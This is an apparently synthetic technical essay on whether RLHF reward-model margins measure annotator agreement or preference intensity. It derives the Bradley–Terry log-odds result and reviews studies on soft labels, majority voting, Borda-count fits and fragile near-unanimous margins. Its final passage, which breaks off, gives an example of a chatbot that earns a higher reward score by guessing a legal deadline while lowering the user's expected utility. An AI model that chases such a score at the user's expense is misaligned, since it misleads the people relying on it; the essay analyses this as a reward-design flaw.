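# Whether Reward-Model Margins Should Encode Preference Intensity or Annotator Agreement

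## What a reward margin is, and what pooled training makes it mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for how good the response is. Companies use reward models to train large language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. The reward margin is the difference between a reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt. If response A scores 2.1 and response B scores 1.7, the margin of A over B is 0.4.

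If the margin of A over B is positive, the model ranks A higher. The size of the margin is harder to interpret, because a preference between two responses can be large in two ways. The agreement rate is the share of a population of raters who prefer A to B. Preference intensity is how much better a given person finds A than B. Often one is high while the other is low. Almost everybody prefers a letter without a spelling mistake to the same letter with one, but few people care much about the difference. People disagree about how bluntly a chatbot should answer a question about a terminal diagnosis, and many on both sides care a lot.

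Researchers disagree about whether a margin should measure preference intensity or annotator agreement. Under idealised conditions, the usual training procedure makes it measure agreement by default, as a few lines of algebra show.

### Pairwise labels and the Bradley–Terry loss

Many tasks have no correct answer to check a response against. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. A person who could write neither poem can usually still say which one she likes more, so developers collect comparisons by showing a rater a prompt and two responses and having the rater pick one.

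Some interfaces ask raters how strongly they prefer a response, as well as which one they prefer. When Anthropic built early versions of its Claude models, its raters answered on an eight-point scale that ran from "A much better" to "B much better" with no neutral middle. By Lambert's account, though, almost everyone who trains a reward model reduces such answers to two labels, "chosen" and "rejected", which discards the reported intensity. Developers also pool comparisons from many raters into one training set with no record of who made which, so one person's answers can no longer be compared with each other. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity a case of hidden context, meaning something that affects the labels but that the reward model never receives as input.

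The step from labels to scores goes through a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that suits the ranking of sports teams from the results of their matches. It treats each response as a player with a strength r. The probability that A beats B is the logistic function, written σ, of the difference in strength:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

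A margin of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being preferred, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. Only the margin enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score changes no predictions. As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, the scores therefore have no natural zero.

Training then adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Each label contributes

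loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is the Bradley–Terry loss. If the current margin of A over B is 1, a rater who chose A adds 0.31 to the loss and a rater who chose B adds 1.31.

### Why the margin settles at the log-odds

Take one prompt and one pair of responses, and suppose that a great many raters have labelled it. Let p be the share who chose A, and let m be the margin of A over B. A share p of the labels contributes −log σ(m) each. For the other labels B is the chosen response, so the margin enters with its sign reversed, and since σ(−m) = 1 − σ(m) they contribute −log(1 − σ(m)) each. The average loss on this pair is

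L(m) = −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(m))

To find the minimum, differentiate with respect to m. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so the derivative of −log σ(m) is −(1 − σ(m)), and the derivative of −log(1 − σ(m)) is σ(m). Putting these together:

L′(m) = −p(1 − σ(m)) + (1 − p)σ(m) = σ(m) − p

The slope is simply the share that the model predicts minus the share that the raters gave. While the prediction is too low, the slope is negative and training pushes the margin up. Once the prediction is too high, training pushes it back down. The slope is zero only where σ(m) = p, and because the second derivative σ(m)(1 − σ(m)) is positive everywhere, that point is the minimum. Solving for m gives

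m* = log( p / (1 − p) )

This quantity is the log-odds, or logit, of the agreement rate. A rate of 50% becomes a margin of 0, 90% becomes 2.20, and 99% becomes 4.60. The only thing about the raters that enters the calculation is the share p. (A developer who feeds in p itself as a soft label, one target of 0.6 in place of ten separate picks, has the same L(m) and so the same minimum.)

Even for a single pair, no finite margin minimizes the loss when all raters prefer the same response. At p = 1 the slope σ(m) − 1 is negative for every m, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes this problem in a common recipe for synthetic data, where an oracle picks the best of N sampled responses and the developer pairs it with the worst or with another chosen at random. The oracle never contradicts itself,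 so the margins grow indefinitely unless something bounds the reward functions. The size of the margin on a unanimous pair therefore depends on the network and the details of its training, and carries little information about the raters.

Few pairs get many labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where 130 language models played more than 1.7 million matches, an average of over 26,000 each. A reward model's training set usually compares each response once, which gives N/2 comparisons for N responses, far too few to estimate a separate score for each. Training still works because the network computes scores from features of the text, so labels on one pair also inform the scores for similar pairs. The margin therefore tracks the average agreement rate across pairs that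 the network treats alike. If the network cannot distinguish a pair on which 90% of annotators choose A from an equally common one on which 50% do, the best single margin for both is the log-odds of 70%, which is 0.85.

### Three populations with one margin

If 60% of the labels on a pair favour A, the margin tends towards log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. Quite different groups of people could have produced those labels.

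In an undecided population, every rater picks A 60% of the time when shown the same pair repeatedly. This variation in one rater's answers to the same question is choice noise. It might mean that she sees little difference between the responses, or that the comparison is hard and she makes mistakes.

In a divided population, 60% of the raters always pick A, 40% always pick B, and all of them care equally.

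In a lopsided population, 60% of people again always pick A and 40% always pick B, but getting A gives the first group 1 unit of utility each and costs the second group 5 units each.

Utility is a number economists use for how good a person finds an outcome, and the difference between a person's utilities for A and for B is her preference intensity. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) defines preference strength this way. The idea that such numbers exist relies on a theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1947: if a person's preferences obey a few axioms, one utility function represents them, and a rational choice is one that maximises its expected value. Lambert doubts that essentially any of the axioms hold for the preferences that RLHF collects, since these drift over time and depend on how the question is framed. This concern is fair and applies to any attempt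 to measure intensity, but the example assumes that the numbers are meaningful.

A response's expected utility is the average utility that raters assign to it. In the divided population, if each person has 1 unit at stake, moving everyone from B to A gains 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 on average. In the lopsided population, the same move changes the average by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. By this measure, A is slightly better than B for the first population and much worse for the second, but the trained margin is 0.405 for both. A developer who interpreted 0.405 as an average benefit would get the sign wrong in the lopsided case. She could not detect the error from the pooled training set, because all three populations produce the same anonymous labels, 60% of which favour A.

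The same mismatch shows up between pairs. Suppose two answers about holiday packing lists differ only in a misplaced comma, and 98% of raters choose the one without the error. The margin is log(0.98/0.02), or 3.89. Suppose two answers about combining medicines differ in that one mentions a dangerous interaction, and 70% of raters choose the one with the warning, while the rest prefer the shorter answer. That margin is 0.85, less than a quarter of the margin for the comma. These margins correctly measure how much raters agree, but they would be a strange measure of how much is at stake.

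### Noise within a rater, or differences between raters

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models that act as automated judges, defines the agreement rate as the probability that an annotator drawn at random from the population would prefer a given response. This rate is an average, p = average over raters h of p(h), where p(h) is the chance that rater h picks response A. In the undecided population every p(h) is 0.6, while in the divided one p(h) is 1 for some raters and 0 for others. Both populations average 0.6, and a pooled label set estimates only that average.

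The Bradley–Terry formula converts a margin into a probability, and Sun and colleagues list the assumptions needed for it to describe human annotation. In their version, each response has a fixed true utility, r₁ or r₂. Each rater adds a personal bias to each response, b₁ and b₂, and picks the one with the higher total. She picks the first response if r₁ + b₁ > r₂ + b₂, which is the same as b₂ − b₁ < r₁ − r₂. Each rater is perfectly consistent, so the randomness in the formula comes entirely from which rater gets the question. If, across raters, b₂ − b₁ follows a standard logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal), the share who pick the first response is σ(r₁ − r₂), which is the Bradley–Terry model. If it follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's closely related model of 1927.

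Sun and colleagues then note that the same formula also follows if the scores are fixed and chance enters through each comparison. In that account, a rater's impression of each response varies from one occasion to the next, as a chess player's form does, and she picks whichever seems better at that moment. The undecided population fits this account, and the divided population fits the account with personal biases. Because both accounts give the same formula, a good fit to the data is not evidence for one over the other.

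Both accounts have a free constant in them. Let b now stand for the spread of the noise, whether it comes from one person's moods or from the variety of people. The probability of choosing A is then σ((u(A) − u(B))/b), where u is utility. The factor 1/b is the scale. It converts a utility difference into choice probabilities, and more noise means a smaller factor. The margin is the product:

margin = scale × utility difference

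*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as the special case in which the noise scale b equals 1. Setting b to 1 is closer to a choice of units than an assumption about people, since, as Sun and colleagues observe, the constant can be absorbed into the utilities. As a result, how often a rater picks A doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. A rater with a utility difference of 0.405 and a noise scale of 1 picks A 60% of the time. So does a rater who cares ten times as much, with a difference of 4.05, but whose answers are ten times as noisy. A rater with no noise picks A every time, whether the difference is 4 or 0.004.

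Still, if the logistic assumption holds with the same spread for every pair, the formula makes margins proportional to average utility differences, so a bigger margin means a bigger average preference. People who read reward scores as utilities rely on this, often without saying so. The lopsided population breaks the assumption. The mean and median of a logistic distribution are equal, so a majority for A implies a positive average, but among the lopsided raters the median person gains 1 from A and the average is −1.4. Pooled labels on that pair can't show whether the assumption holds, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can recover expected utility from comparisons like these in general.

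### Scores that have to add up

A reward model gives each response one score, so the margins between responses are linked. The margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus the margin of B over C, because r(B) cancels.

If margins are log-odds, then log-odds must add, so odds must multiply. Suppose 60% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, which are odds of 1.5 to 1 in each case. Multiplying these gives odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, a rate of 2.25/3.25, or 69%. The corresponding margins are about 0.405 each and add to about 0.81.

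Real populations need not follow this rule. If every rater has a fixed ranking of the three responses, then 60% for A over B and 60% for B over C are compatible with any rate for A over C from 20% to 100%. At the low end, the majority preferences form a circle. Suppose 20% of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another 40% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 40% rank them C, A, B. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer C to A. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, also observe that a population's preferences can be circular when no individual's are. They take this as a reason to replace the reward model with a network that looks at both responses at once and predicts the agreement rate directly. The margins can also fail to add without a circle, as they would if 85% of raters preferred A to C.

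Pukdee and colleagues, in their paper on what preference learning recovers, show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the population's true preference rate and the rate the model predicts. Each pair is weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The divergence measures how poorly the predicted rate approximates the true one, and it is zero only when the two are the same. So if some set of scores reproduces all the true rates, and the network can express it, minimizing the loss recovers those rates and every margin is the log-odds of its agreement rate. Otherwise, training finds the closest fit, with more weight on the pairs that occur more often.

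Developers can guarantee an exact fit by drawing the chosen and rejected responses independently of each other, for example from a strong generator and a weak one. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among chosen responses to its frequency among rejected ones. However, a "60% agreement rate" in such data describes the two generators and may not involve any raters.

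### The best fit orders responses by Borda count

The fitted scores depend on which pairs occur, which complicates the general case. Munos and colleagues stress this as a weakness of reward models, since the best scores change with the policy that generated the responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a simpler case with a finite set of responses, unlimited labels, and comparisons drawn uniformly, so that every pair is equally common. They show in Theorem 3.1 that the fitted scores then put the responses in the same order as their Borda counts. A response's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the other responses. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns points for every rival that a voter ranks below her. In symbols, r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b).

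The reason lies in the slope from the single-pair derivation. The score r(a) appears in every pair that includes a, and each such pair contributes its predicted rate minus its true rate. At the minimum these contributions sum to zero:

sum over c of [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0, for every response a

So the fit need not get any single rate right, but for each response the predicted wins have to add up to the actual wins. Now let every response also tie with itself, which adds ½ to both totals and changes nothing. Define G(s) as the sum of σ(s − r(c)) over all responses c, including the response itself. This is one and the same function for everybody, and it rises with s. The condition says that G(r(a)) equals the number of responses times BC(a). A rising function preserves order, so a higher Borda count means a higher score. (A penalty on large scores, which they add to make sure that a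 minimum exists, is also rising in s and leaves the argument intact.)

An example from their appendix shows how this can affect a margin. Suppose 60% of raters value response a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response b is worth 3 to 90% of raters, including everyone who likes a, and 1 to the others. Every rater values response c at 2. Then 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and 90% prefer b to c. If each response's comparison with itself counts as a tie, the Borda counts are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c. So the reward model ranks b first, although most raters prefer a to b and a has the higher expected utility, 6 against 2.8.

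One can solve the conditions for the scores themselves. With c at 0, a comes out at about 1.03 and b at about 1.17.

| Pair | Raters who prefer the one named first | Rate that the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 46% |
| a over c | 60% | 74% |
| b over c | 90% | 76% |

The fitted win rates for a have the same total as the observed ones (0.46 + 0.74 and 0.6 + 0.6 are both 1.2), but no individual rate is right, and the margin of a over b is −0.15. If the training set had held only a and b, the margin would have been 0.405. Adding c to the comparisons moved the majority's choice below its rival, although nobody's opinion of a or b changed.

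Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count equals the average, over raters, of the response's percentile in each rater's own list, so utilities affect it only through how each rater ranks the responses. The 60% who value a at 10 would contribute the same if they valued it at 3.1, because it would top their list either way. A strong preference can still affect the count when many other responses fall between the two being compared, since it then spans more places. This effect is limited with three responses and can be larger with the thousands of answers a language model might give, though Siththaranjan and colleagues expect the extremes to be flattened when each rater's utilities roughly follow a bell curve.

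### What the margin ought to measure

Researchers have taken three positions on this question. Li and colleagues, who study automated judges rather than reward margins, argue that the right target is agreement, meaning the full split of opinion in a population, so that a 50/50 question looks different from an 80/20 one. Kaufmann and colleagues want differences in reward to track intensity, because binary choices show only which option people prefer, and a system that weighs a risky action against a safe one has to know how much people prefer one outcome to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which predicts a spread of possible rewards for each response and so separates how good the response is on average from how much its reception varies.

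## The case for agreement: training on soft labels

A practical advantage of having margins encode agreement, rather than something else, is that a developer can check whether they are right. She can take 200 pairs with reward-model margins near 0.85, which corresponds to 70% agreement, and show each pair to one new rater from the population that supplied the training labels. Raters should pick the higher-scoring response in about 140 pairs. If they pick it in only 120, the margins are too large, and she knows roughly by how much. The test needs only one rater per pair, and raters don't have to report how strongly they prefer a response.

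A model whose predicted rates match the observed frequencies in this way is called calibrated. Calibration alone is a weak test, since a model can pass it by predicting the average rate for every pair. A stricter test scores each prediction against the label and averages the scores. A scoring rule is proper if predicting the true rate gives the best expected score. The Bradley–Terry loss is proper because it is lowest when σ(m) = p. A developer can therefore compare how well two models estimate agreement by computing this loss on labels from held-out raters.

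Nobody can run the same test on intensity, because no rater's choice is an observation of a utility. Intensity also requires a comparison between people. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives each person a utility function but leaves its unit open, so doubling all of one person's utilities changes none of her choices. To claim that B's supporters in the lopsided population have five times as much at stake as A's, one needs a unit common to both groups, and their choices don't supply it. Counting raters requires no such unit. (It does give every rater's choice the same weight, which is a moral position of its own.)

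### Win rate and what binary labels support

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove a theorem that formalizes this advantage. In their setup, someone chooses a set of prompts and two sources of responses, and a label records which of two responses a rater preferred. An evaluation is any rule that assigns a language model a numerical score relative to an opponent model. They impose two conditions that an evaluation must meet to be consistent with the data.

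The first is preference-consistency. When there is one prompt and the model and its opponent each have one fixed answer, the model's score must rise whenever the share of raters who prefer its answer rises. The second is prevalence-consistency. If a model behaves like generator 1 30% of the time and like generator 2 the other 70%, its score must be 30% of the first generator's score plus 70% of the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

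Only one family of evaluations meets both conditions. Any comparison of a model with an opponent on a set of prompts can be broken down into cases with one prompt and one answer from each. The second condition makes the overall score an average of the scores in these cases. The first condition makes the score in each case h(p), where p is the agreement rate and h is a strictly increasing function. If h(p) = p, the overall score is the ordinary win rate. If h is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the overall score is the model's average reward minus the opponent's.

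The theorem leaves h open, and the choice can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model X beats the opponent with 99% of raters on half the prompts and with 40% on the rest, while model Y beats it with 75% on every prompt. Y has the higher win rate, 75% against 69.5%, but X has the higher average log-odds, about 2.1 against 1.1. Zhang and Ranganath show that if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, the best possible model is the same for every h. Developers mostly compare imperfect models, though, and those can rank differently by agreement rate than by margin.

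The proof also assumes binary labels. Its two conditions don't cover ratings of how strongly raters prefer a response, so the theorem gives a developer who collects such ratings no reason to ignore them. Most developers, however, have only binary choices and don't want to add assumptions about utility, and the theorem does establish that they have only agreement rates to work with.

### One soft label or many hard ones

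If agreement is the target, the natural training label is the observed share of raters, a soft label. Training on it may look like a departure from the usual recipe, but the two losses are identical. Suppose five raters see a pair and three pick A. If all five labels go into the training set separately, their average loss is

(1/5) × [3 × (−log σ(m)) + 2 × (−log(1 − σ(m)))] = −0.6 log σ(m) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(m))

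The right-hand side is the cross-entropy between the soft label 0.6 and the model's prediction. The two sides are equal at every margin, so they have the same slope and minimum. Separate labels and soft labels still weight pairs differently when the number of raters varies. A pair with ten raters counts ten times if the developer enters each label separately, but once if the developer combines them into a single soft label.

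A developer who keeps every label is therefore already training on agreement. She stops doing so if she uses majority voting, collecting several labels for a pair and keeping only the winner. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a paper on social choice and AI, reports that a single hard label per item is the more common practice, and that majority or plurality voting is a standard way to get it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the same practice in reward modelling.

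Majority voting inflates margins. If 60% of the population prefers A, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will pick A 68.3% of the time (34.6% with three votes, 25.9% with four and 7.8% with five). A reward model trained on the majority labels of many similar pairs therefore settles at a margin of 0.77, the log-odds of 68.3%, instead of 0.405, the log-odds of the true 60% rate.

| Raters who prefer A | Correct margin | Five-rater majorities for A | Margin after voting |
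|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 59% | 0.38 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 68% | 0.77 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 84% | 1.64 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 99% | 4.75 |

A developer who pays for more raters to be surer of each label ends up with a model that exaggerates consensus more. At a true rate of 60%, the margin after voting is 0.61 with three raters per pair, 0.77 with five and about 1.70 with 25.

Majority voting is defensible when every pair has five raters, because the inflation is then close to a constant factor, between 1.9 and 2.2 across the table, and dividing every margin by two would nearly correct it. This correction is called temperature scaling, and engineers choose the divisor on held-out data. It fails if some pairs had three raters and others 25, since no single divisor suits both. It also can't restore differences that the network never learned. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) reports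 evidence on this from 9,553 comments, each graded by five raters for the severity of cyberbullying. A model trained on the distribution of grades beat every baseline on three measures of distributional accuracy, even after all the models had the same calibration step. On comments with split grades, a temperature-scaled baseline still put most of its probability on one grade, while the model trained on the distribution followed the shape of the split.

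There is also a theoretical argument for majority voting. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) compares estimators that use all the labels with estimators that use aggregated labels. Those that use aggregated labels learn more slowly but are more robust. Using all the labels makes it easier to get a calibrated model, and an estimator that uses them well learns faster, provided that it models the labelling process correctly or can learn it. This condition matters for reward models because the Bradley–Terry formula is an assumption about the labelling process, and populations with circular preferences violate it.

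### What the experiments found

Most of the experimental evidence for soft labels comes from classification. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on frozen embeddings, using either the full distribution of human labels or the majority label as the target. Their three datasets covered whether one sentence follows from another (100 raters per item), politeness (about seven) and hard-to-classify photographs (about 50). On the first dataset, accuracy was 55.3% with soft labels and 51.8% with majority labels. There was no statistically significant difference on the other two.

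The larger gains were in how closely the predictions matched the human distribution. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in Kullback–Leibler divergence of 32%, but the values in their results table work out to 32% on the photographs, 13% on sentence inference and 16% on politeness. All three are statistically significant. The soft-label models were also more uncertain on the items the raters disagreed on.

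There is much less evidence from preference data. Accuracy, the share of pairs on which a reward model scores the preferred response higher, is also a poor test of soft labels, because it depends only on the sign of the margin, while soft labels mainly change its size.

Fang and colleagues train with soft labels on four preference datasets (MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM). They were testing a reward model that also predicts a variance, so their gains don't isolate the effect of the labels. They object that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin. If margins should encode agreement, this is correct, since a pair with a 50% label should get a margin of 0. It is a fault if one also wants to know whether the raters were indifferent or disagreed.

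The evidence is thin partly because few preference datasets have several raters per pair. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent judgments for every response. Most comparisons in one of its datasets had a single labeller, so only a small subset was usable. In another, the "annotators" were reward models trained on different objectives.

### Four raters and five possible targets

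Even pairs with several raters rarely have many. With four raters, a soft label can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If 60% of the population prefers one response, the label will be exactly 0 or 1 on about 16% of such pairs, even though the population is divided. Training the margin to match the log-odds of each soft label would give those pairs infinite targets.

Cross-entropy avoids this because it never takes the logarithm of a label. The average of the five possible labels, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.6, so over many similar pairs the margin still tends to 0.405. The coarse labels do harm when the network is large enough to memorise individual pairs and fits the chance split in each pair's votes.

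Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested whether the form of the label matters when votes are few. For each of the 10,000 photographs in their dataset, CIFAR-10H, many people had chosen one of ten categories. They compared soft labels with training on the same votes one hard label at a time, either cycling through an image's actual votes, one per pass over the data, or drawing a fresh label at each pass at random in proportion to the votes. They prove that random drawing has the same expected loss as the soft label, so the two differ only in noise. In the two-response case, the soft label gives the slope σ(m) − p at every step, while randomly drawn hard labels give σ(m) − 1 on some steps and σ(m) on others. The average is the same, but the hard labels add a variance of p(1 − p), which is greatest on the most divided items.

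| Votes per image | Soft label | Cycling through votes | Random draw each pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.560 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.537 | 0.549 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.524 | 0.529 |

Scores are average cross-entropy against the full human distribution, so lower is better. Randomly drawn hard labels scored better than soft labels in every comparison, but with only five training runs per setting, none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple testing. With all the votes available, soft labels and random drawing effectively tied at 0.510 and 0.505, while majority voting scored 0.728. The equivalence therefore held in practice, and the important difference was whether the training set kept the minority's votes.

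In another check, they drew one label per image and kept it for 50 passes before drawing again, and the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. An ordinary preference dataset with one label per pair never redraws that label. Reward models usually train for far fewer passes than the 200 in this experiment, so the damage may be smaller, but nobody in these studies measured it.

### Automated judges that report a rate

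Instead of using a reward score, Li and colleagues trained automated judges to output the share of annotators who would prefer the second of two responses. Each judge sees both responses at once, so it doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption that preference probabilities depend on the difference between the responses' individual scores.

They had two ways to train it. With several votes per pair, they fine-tuned the judge to write out the observed share. With one vote per pair, they used reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule as the reward. If the judge states q and the vote is y (1 or 0), the Brier reward is 1 − (q − y)². When the true rate is p, the expected reward is

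1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The judge's expected score has slope 2(p − q) in q, so stating q = p maximizes it, even though the judge sees only single votes.

Both methods used 50,000 votes. Fine-tuning used 5,000 prompts with ten votes each, and reinforcement learning used 50,000 prompts with one vote each. On Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the mean squared error against the ten-vote rate on held-out prompts was 0.097 for fine-tuning and 0.076 for reinforcement learning with the Brier reward. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute the lower error to the wider range of prompts, but the training methods also differed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer should buy more pairs or more votes per pair.

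Temperature scaling was again a strong alternative to training. Applied to the untuned Gemma judge, it gave an error of 0.084 and a slightly lower calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) than the trained judge had, 0.083 against 0.088. The trained judge picked the majority's choice more often, 87% of the time against 81%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the trained judge did better on all three measures. Even the best Gemma error, 0.076, corresponds to a typical miss of 28 percentage points, more than the sampling noise in ten votes can explain.

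A bigger reservation is that the judges learned the split of a simulated population. The votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered each comparison as a randomly drawn persona. Li and colleagues did test the judges on 1,000 comparisons with three human raters each, and the Gemma judge agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But that tests whether a judge picks the winner, and three votes per comparison are too few to check the predicted split.

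### Smaller margins for contested pairs

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to bring agreement into an ordinary reward model whose training data have one label per pair. They asked Llama 3 70B for ten synthetic votes on each pair and computed an offset from the split:

offset = |votes for A − 5| / 5

A 5–5 split gives an offset of 0, a 9–1 split gives 0.8, and a unanimous vote gives 1. Adding the offset changes the loss to −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − offset). The more the annotators agree, the further apart the model must score the two responses to reach the same loss. An evenly split pair is unaffected. The method comes from Meta's Llama 2, where the offset reflected how strongly a rater said she preferred the chosen response.

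For the test, three annotators looked at 25 pairs from each of six datasets and guessed how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The correlation between their average guess and the reward model's prediction rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 prompts that allow several good answers, and stayed at 0.80 on the 44 with one correct answer. On the two datasets that the model had not trained on, it rose from 0.38 to 0.49. That last comparison uses only 50 pairs and has no error bars, so the improvement is suggestive at best.

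The problem that soft-label training addresses also appears elsewhere. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), one reward model's correlation with human ratings fell from 0.25 on 500 pairs to 0.11 on the 325 where raters disagreed most.

A side effect of the offset is that σ(m) no longer returns the agreement rate. Suppose the synthetic votes match the population and the training labels are unbiased. Setting the slope of the new loss to zero then gives a margin of 0.45 instead of 0.41 for a 60% pair, and 2.91 instead of 2.20 for a 90% pair. Contested pairs have smaller margins only by comparison, because the loss has stretched the others more. A soft label built from the same ten votes would have kept σ(m) equal to the agreement rate. Padmakumar and colleagues also call their offset a measure of the "strength" of the group's preference, but it measures the group's consensus. The word "strength"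 could easily lead a developer to think that her model's margins now reflect how much people care.

### Margins near unanimity

The margin is the log-odds of the agreement rate, so it is very sensitive to small changes in the rate near 0% and 100%. It rises by 0.20 when the rate goes from 50% to 55%, but by 0.70 when the rate goes from 98% to 99%. A small change in the rate p changes the margin by about 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, which is 4 times at 50% and about 100 times at 99%. On a pair where every careful reader would pick A, the few votes for B come from people who misread or clicked the wrong button. If 1% of raters do this, the margin is 4.6, and if 2% do, it is 3.9, so the model's largest margins depend heavily on how careless the raters were.

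Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that the trouble spreads to pairs that nobody rated. Suppose 99% of raters prefer A to C, only 2% prefer C to B, and the dataset has no comparison of A with B. Scores must add up, so the margin of A over B is the sum of the other two, 4.60 − 3.89 = 0.70, which predicts that 67% will prefer A. Now let two training runs each miss the first rate by about one percentage point:

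| Learned rate, A over C | Margin, A over C | Margin, A over B | Predicted rate, A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 5.32 | 99.5% |
| 98.01% | 3.90 | 0.005 | 50% |

The two models look almost identical on the data, but one predicts near-unanimity about A and B and the other predicts an even split. (The paper prints 96% for the first prediction, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

They then looked for the effect in a language model. They created datasets of stated preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird, fixed one preference at 99%, varied a second from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and left the third pair out. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset with direct preference optimization, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The model's preference on the missing pair jumped from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small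 changes in the data. Some of the jumps fell outside the region the theory predicts, which Xu and Kankanhalli tentatively attribute to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in optimization. The experiment therefore shows that abrupt shifts happen, but only partly supports the theory's explanation for them.

They conclude that a developer must either accept this fragility or deliberately weaken near-unanimous preferences in the data. The second option is a drawback for the agreement view, because a weakened 99% is no longer an accurate estimate of agreement. A developer could also stop deriving rates from scores. A judge that reads both responses and estimates the agreement rate directly doesn't have to infer how A compares with B from how each compares with C. For pairs that people did rate, a developer can also convert the margin back to a rate with σ before using it, which makes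 the gap between 98% and 99% one percentage point again.

### Whose agreement

A rate of 60% depends on who the raters are. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) measured how much the group matters on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons between six language models, each rated by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. On 2,885 comparisons, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. Even there, the crowdworkers' verdict differed from the experts' 23.6% of the time, counting a tie as a verdict, and the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha regards 9.2% as a lower bound, since pairs on which each group is unanimous are probably the easier ones.

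On one of those reversed pairs, the soft label from all four raters is 0.5 and the target margin is 0, the same as if four undecided raters had split evenly by chance. The result of the held-out test from the start of this section also depends on the group of raters. A model trained on crowdworkers can pass with new crowdworkers and fail with experts, and both results are valid.

The reversals largely cancelled when Jha ranked the six models by win rate, and both groups gave the same ranking. Jha conjectures that they would not cancel this way for a reward model, because it learns from individual pairs, but tests the idea only on automated judges. All three judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A developer who knew each rater's group could train on each group's rate instead of the average of the two. Jha looked for other datasets that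 would allow this, but PRISM has one participant per conversation and HelpSteer2 does not include annotator identities.

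## The case for intensity: training on how strongly raters prefer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long she has to appeal a court decision. The chatbot can tell her where to look up the deadline, which is a middling answer. It can also name a date, which is a good answer if the date is right and a bad one if it is wrong. All raters would rank the three answers the same way, but 5% of the time a rater misreads or clicks the wrong button. So 95% of labels favour the middling answer over the bad one, and 95% favour the good answer over the middling one.

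Each of these agreement rates gives a margin of 2.94. With the bad answer at 0, the middling one scores 2.94 and the good one 5.89. If the chatbot has a chance q of knowing the right date, naming one has an expected score of 5.89q, which beats 2.94 when q is above 50%. Suppose that the user's utility is −10 for a wrong date, 0 for having to look it up, and 1 for the right date. Naming a date then has an expected utility of q − 10(1 − q), or 11q − 10, which is positive only if q is above 10/11, about 91%. A chatbot that is 70% sure would get a higher expected score by guessing (4.12 against 2.94), but the user's expected utility would be −2.3.

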